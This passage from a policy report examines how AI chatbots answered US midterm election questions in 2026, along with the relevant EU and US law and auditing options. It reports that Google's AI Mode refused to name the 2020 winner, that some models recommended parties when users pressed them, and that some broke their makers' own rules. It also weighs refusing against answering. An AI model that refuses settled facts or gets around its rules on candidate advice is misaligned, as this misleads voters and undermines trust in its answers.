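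OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ruled out using them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. Five days before the midterms, OpenAI replaced it with a version organised around five values, including honesty and human agency, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two and found the red lines unchanged (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The new version warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Applied to voting, that would let ChatGPT point out a consequence the user had overlooked, but not choose a party for them.

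#### Anthropic and the shared supplier

Democracy Works (2024) announced in February 2024 that it would help Anthropic direct Claude's American users to reliable election information through a pop-up linking to its TurboVote service. In other countries, Anthropic sent voters to bodies such as the UK Electoral Commission.

In 2026, Anthropic kept the link as a banner and then announced that state-by-state information from Democracy Works would appear in Claude's conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic now both get voting information from this non-profit. That makes errors easier to correct, but a mistake in the shared data could reach users of both chatbots.

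Anthropic also forbids people to use Claude to run deceptive campaigns or spread misleading information about voting. It tested two models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, and they responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, the rates were 94 and 90 percent. These tests did not measure whether Claude answers voters' questions correctly.

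#### Google's changing settings

Google's approach has been the hardest to classify. In February 2026, it began answering election questions with lists of links instead of AI summaries. States United asked Google's AI why, and the answer mentioned accuracy, complaints from publishers and making AI search more "monetizable". States United treats this as Google's stated rationale, but an AI model's explanation is weak evidence of its owner's motives.

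In September, the Brazilian outlet Jornal Já reported that Google had placed worldwide restrictions on Gemini's answers about elections, candidates and electoral calendars to avoid spreading outdated or false information (*Eleições 2026*, 2026). On the same day, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) listed Gemini among the chatbots that were becoming more open to questions about the midterms. Both reports could be right if Google uses different settings in different countries or products.

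In late October, AI Mode, Google's conversational search, stopped giving Americans the winner of the 2020 presidential election. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, reports that AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024 but referred users who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that Google's Gemini app named Joe Biden. Journalists who connected through other countries also got a direct answer from AI Mode.

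Google blamed a "technology gap" for AI Mode's failure to say who won the 2020 election, and the problem seemed to be fixed within a day or so. AI Mode had also declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election, which suggests that a filter was blocking some American election questions but not others. That doesn't explain why it named the winners of the 2016 and 2024 elections, though. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) points out that nobody outside Google can check the company's explanation.

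#### The other companies

Amazon paused Alexa's voter guides after the Washington Post's test, a narrow refusal since Alexa could still answer other election questions. Schaul and Duncan noticed that ChatGPT appeared to respond differently to voter guide requests after they contacted OpenAI. By then, early voting had begun in Texas, and voters who had already used a faulty guide had no way of knowing about either change.

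Microsoft told the Post that it was looking into the results and that Copilot aims to provide accurate, authoritative election information. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, did not reply. The table places Meta, SpaceXAI and Perplexity by how their chatbots behaved in tests, because tests are a better guide than general statements about accuracy.

| Company | Main way of answering | Notable change in 2026 |
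|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensed data for voting logistics and results, web pages with links for the rest | Added Democracy Works and Associated Press data |
| Anthropic | Web pages with links, plus a banner that leads to TurboVote | Announced Democracy Works data inside Claude |
| Google | Web pages with links, but sometimes only a list of links or a referral to officials | Replaced many election summaries with links |
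| Microsoft | Web pages with links | Began reviewing the Post's findings |
| Amazon | Established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia | Paused voter guides |
| Meta | Web pages with links, including Facebook and Instagram | – |
| SpaceXAI | Web pages with links; recommends a candidate if told to | – |
| Perplexity | Web pages with links, usually without naming a district | – |

### Do chatbots follow the rules?

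A company's models may not always follow its published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their makers' own published rules, using other models as judges. One Anthropic model followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Companies have since replaced these models, and a judge model made by the same company as the tested model may interpret a rule the same way. The results are still a reason to check how models behave as well as what the rules say.

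Rules against recommending candidates are especially easy to get around. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. They describe the companies' approach as discouraging such answers without fully refusing, so persistent users get advice that more hesitant users don't. The libertarian in Atlanta who got a recommendation by asking ChatGPT to use voting records told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wasn't sure everything in the answer was correct.

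In October 2026, the research studio Convovo gave Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol the names of nearly 500 midterm races and told them to pick one candidate in each, with no information about the voter. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

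Grok's web searches may have contributed, since they returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of answers and posts on X for 41 percent. OpenAI again objected to the use of a developer interface. The objection is fair, because ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate in the Princeton audit of real accounts. But other companies build voter tools on the same developer interfaces, and the instructions those companies write may be the only safeguard.

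### When is refusing better than answering?

Refusing to answer looks safer than risking a wrong answer, which a voter may not discover until it is too late. A voter who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere, but refusal helps only people who then find the right information.

Answering an election question can mislead a voter, while refusing can leave the voter with no answer or a wrong one. If these outcomes are equally bad, answering does less harm than refusing whenever the share of answers that would mislead a voter is smaller than the share of refused voters who would end up with no answer or a wrong one.

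Gardner's study found that 5.9 percent of answers about voting logistics could mislead. At that rate, refusing to answer would be better only if more than 94 of every 100 refused voters found the rule elsewhere. The Post found the wrong congressional district in 22 percent of the guides that named one, so for that question refusing would be better if more than 78 of every 100 found the right district. Official lookup tools make this possible if people use them. Being misled may also be worse than getting no answer. If it is twice as bad, answering questions about voting logistics does less harm than refusing only when more than about 12 percent of refused voters would not find the rule elsewhere.

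Nobody has measured *u*. OpenAI counted how many answers directed people to CanIVote.org in 2024, but didn't publish how many people followed the link. Pew's data on Google searches suggest that many wouldn't follow it, because people rarely clicked links inside summaries. The planned Stanford Impact Labs audit may show which questions chatbots refuse.

Refusals probably do the most harm to people with the fewest other ways to get an answer, such as first-time voters who don't know which office to call and people who read little English. Spanish speakers in Gardner's study already got refusals, errors or blank answers more than twice as often as English speakers. Wrong answers do the most harm to people who trust the chatbot enough not to check, and to voters in states that have recently changed their rules.

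Refusing to state a settled fact can also make it seem doubtful, as when a chatbot names the winners of the 2016 and 2024 elections but not of 2020, even though courts repeatedly rejected Trump's claim that the 2020 election was rigged. An editorial writer at The Philadelphia Inquirer asked whether Gemini was "trying to win a republican primary". Google may not have intended to cast doubt on the result, but users can't tell that from the answer.

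The case for refusing is stronger when a voter asks whom to choose, because refusing withholds no facts and the chatbot can still compare the candidates on issues the voter names. A company could also allow recommendations only after the voter has stated and confirmed priorities, which would rule out the kind of answer Convovo's test produced.

A chatbot can answer a question about voting logistics and also refer the voter to officials. States United recommends a standing banner outside the generated text, because it remains useful when the answer is wrong and stays in place when the answer format changes, as Google's did. It also recommends that every answer link directly to the state election website and that chatbots place official sources ahead of Wikipedia. In States United's second round of tests, Wikipedia supplied 12 percent of all links, and ChatGPT's answers about candidates for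 governor contained more than five Wikipedia links on average. Almost none of the answers about candidates linked to a state election site.

### European law

Peters and colleagues read two EU laws on technology and elections as requiring assessments of AI applications that influence elections, and note that no standard audit exists for this. It isn't clear, though, that either law requires an assessment of an ordinary chatbot.

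#### The AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems, including those "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. The list excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

Whether a system falls into the category depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider says in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Companies present ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as general assistants, and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid election interference, so a general chatbot probably falls outside the category even if many people ask it how to vote.

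The answer could be different for a company that advertised its chatbot as a voting adviser, or for a developer that built a party-matching tool on someone else's model. The developer could argue that helping a voter compare parties is not "influencing" them. The Act also exempts listed systems that don't pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence decisions, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A matching tool that remembers a user's political views might therefore be hard to exempt.

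Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep automatic logs, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, the duties did not apply to any chatbot or voting tool during the 2026 elections.

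Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice that helps them comply lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The rules are meant for large-scale harm, such as a model that can manipulate many people, and are poorly suited to errors like a chatbot giving the wrong registration deadline.

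#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. After the European Commission designates such a service, its owner must assess risks to civic discourse and elections every year, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine the owner up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

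Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have been designated services since 2023, so Google and Microsoft should cover the AI summaries these services show in their risk assessments. In March 2024 the Commission asked both companies how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI, including false answers and manipulation of services that could mislead voters. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X, also a designated service, had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. That investigation was prompted by sexualised images, not election answers.

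ChatGPT is harder to classify because the DSA has no category for chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The duties would start four months after the Commission designated that function as a search engine, which it had not done by early 2026. Designating only the search function would leave out answers ChatGPT gives without searching, and voters can't easily tell which answers those are. Claude and Perplexity would come under these duties only if they had enough EU users and the Commission designated them too.

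#### The Dutch authority's case

The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of algorithms, argued that biased voting advice from chatbots threatens free and fair elections. In October 2025 it warned companies to stop such advice but didn't fine anyone or order a change.

It would need a firmer legal basis to enforce the demand. It could argue under the AI Act that a company that knows its chatbot gives voting advice and lets this continue has accepted that use. But this argument is uncertain, because the Act defines intended purpose mainly by what the provider says.

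Data protection law may suit the authority better. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, which includes a person's question about which party fits their views. The company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. A regulator could use this rule to question how long a chatbot stores information about a user's politics, but not to require accurate or balanced advice.

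### American law

No general federal law in the United States requires a chatbot to answer election questions accurately or impartially. The First Amendment would also make it difficult for the government to dictate what a consumer chatbot may say about candidates.

The July 2025 order on "ideological neutrality" avoids part of this problem because it covers only what the government buys. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem can lose the contract and may have to pay to remove the system.

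The order doesn't apply to a voter's own ChatGPT or Claude account. It could still affect the answers voters get, since a company that adjusts a model to win federal contracts may sell the same model to everyone else. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this has happened.

#### State laws on false voting information

Several states make it a crime to mislead people about how to vote. Virginia forbids knowingly giving a registered voter false information about the date, time or place of an election in order to stop them from voting. Minnesota forbids deception about the time, place or manner of an election in order to prevent someone from voting.

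Laws like these target people who lie on purpose. A company whose chatbot gives last year's deadline doesn't know that the particular answer is false or want the voter to miss the election. The laws could apply to somebody who used a chatbot to mass-produce false instructions, but even then a conviction isn't certain. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors had charged him under a federal conspiracy law, and the court found too little evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.

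Civil claims are also difficult. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for what other people post, but courts have not settled whether it covers text that a chatbot writes. A candidate whom a chatbot accuses of a crime could sue for defamation. But in May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the user had received warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes. A voter who missed a deadline would have to prove that the chatbot's answer was the cause, and the only record of that answer might be in the voter's own account.

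State officials can also use consumer protection law against chatbot companies. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called this a possible deceptive business practice. A law that lets officials punish a company for a chatbot's false polling date could also let them pursue a company for an opinion they dislike.

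In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law. The group is unlikely to challenge long-standing bans on lying to voters, because they aren't about AI. It would be more likely to challenge new state rules written specifically for chatbots.

OpenAI supports two federal bills on AI and elections. One would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the other would have the Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Neither bill would cover a chatbot accidentally giving someone the wrong deadline.

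### What auditors can and cannot see

Auditors can ask chatbots their own questions and compare the answers across companies, languages and dates, which is enough to catch a wrong registration deadline. They usually can't see what other people asked, or which memories, hidden instructions and filters shaped the answers.

Researchers' access to chatbots also differs between companies. De la Fuente and colleagues had to question Meta's chatbot by hand. They reset its memory between questions but couldn't confirm that the reset worked completely, so they warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

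The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton used volunteers' own accounts, so it could measure the effect of real memories without reading the conversations that created them. But the project covered only one chatbot over four days, and its sample of 160 volunteers in five states can't show what happens to unusual users or in small places.

Auditors also can't tell why an answer changed. When AI Mode stopped naming the 2020 winner, outsiders could document the refusal and where it applied, but they had to rely on Google to explain the cause. Companies could publish a dated record of changes to their election settings, much as Anthropic already publishes some system prompts. This would reveal nothing about users. The main objection is security, because people who want to manipulate answers would also read the record.

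#### Access to conversations

Real conversations with chatbots would show how often voters receive wrong answers and whether some groups receive more of them. These conversations are also sensitive, because a question about a ballot may contain a home address, and a request for advice may reveal a person's religion, health and politics.

Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, as people did for the WildChat collection. This is the simplest way to respect consent, but donors can't consent for the relatives, colleagues or neighbours they mention. Donation also tends to leave out people who guard their privacy, whose questions may be different.

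Another option is to give approved researchers direct access. The DSA already allows this for designated services, if the research concerns risks such as those to elections. However, removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. In a small town, someone who asks about a school board race and mentions a job at the local clinic could be easy to identify. Researchers would need to work inside a secure system, and even then they would be reading questions that people believed were private.

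In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case and that the order invaded its users' privacy. The court thought that removing personal details and limiting access to the logs gave enough protection. An audit of election answers would need far fewer conversations, but selecting them by political content would make the collection more sensitive.

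Researchers could also send the company a test program to run, so that they never see any conversations. The program would find questions about voting logistics, check the answers against official rules and return only totals, such as the error rate for each state. Totals can still expose people when a group is small, so the company would have to suppress results for counties with few users. It would also have to keep conversations long enough to test them, even when users want to delete them, and hackers or prosecutors could seek the stored conversations.

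A button in chatbots could let voters report wrong election answers while keeping control of the evidence. Users could remove their address and any other private details before the report sent the question, answer and links to an independent body. The reports would include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they wouldn't give an error rate. Users might also share more than they meant to, particularly if the answer drew on earlier conversations, so the button would need to show exactly what it was about to send.
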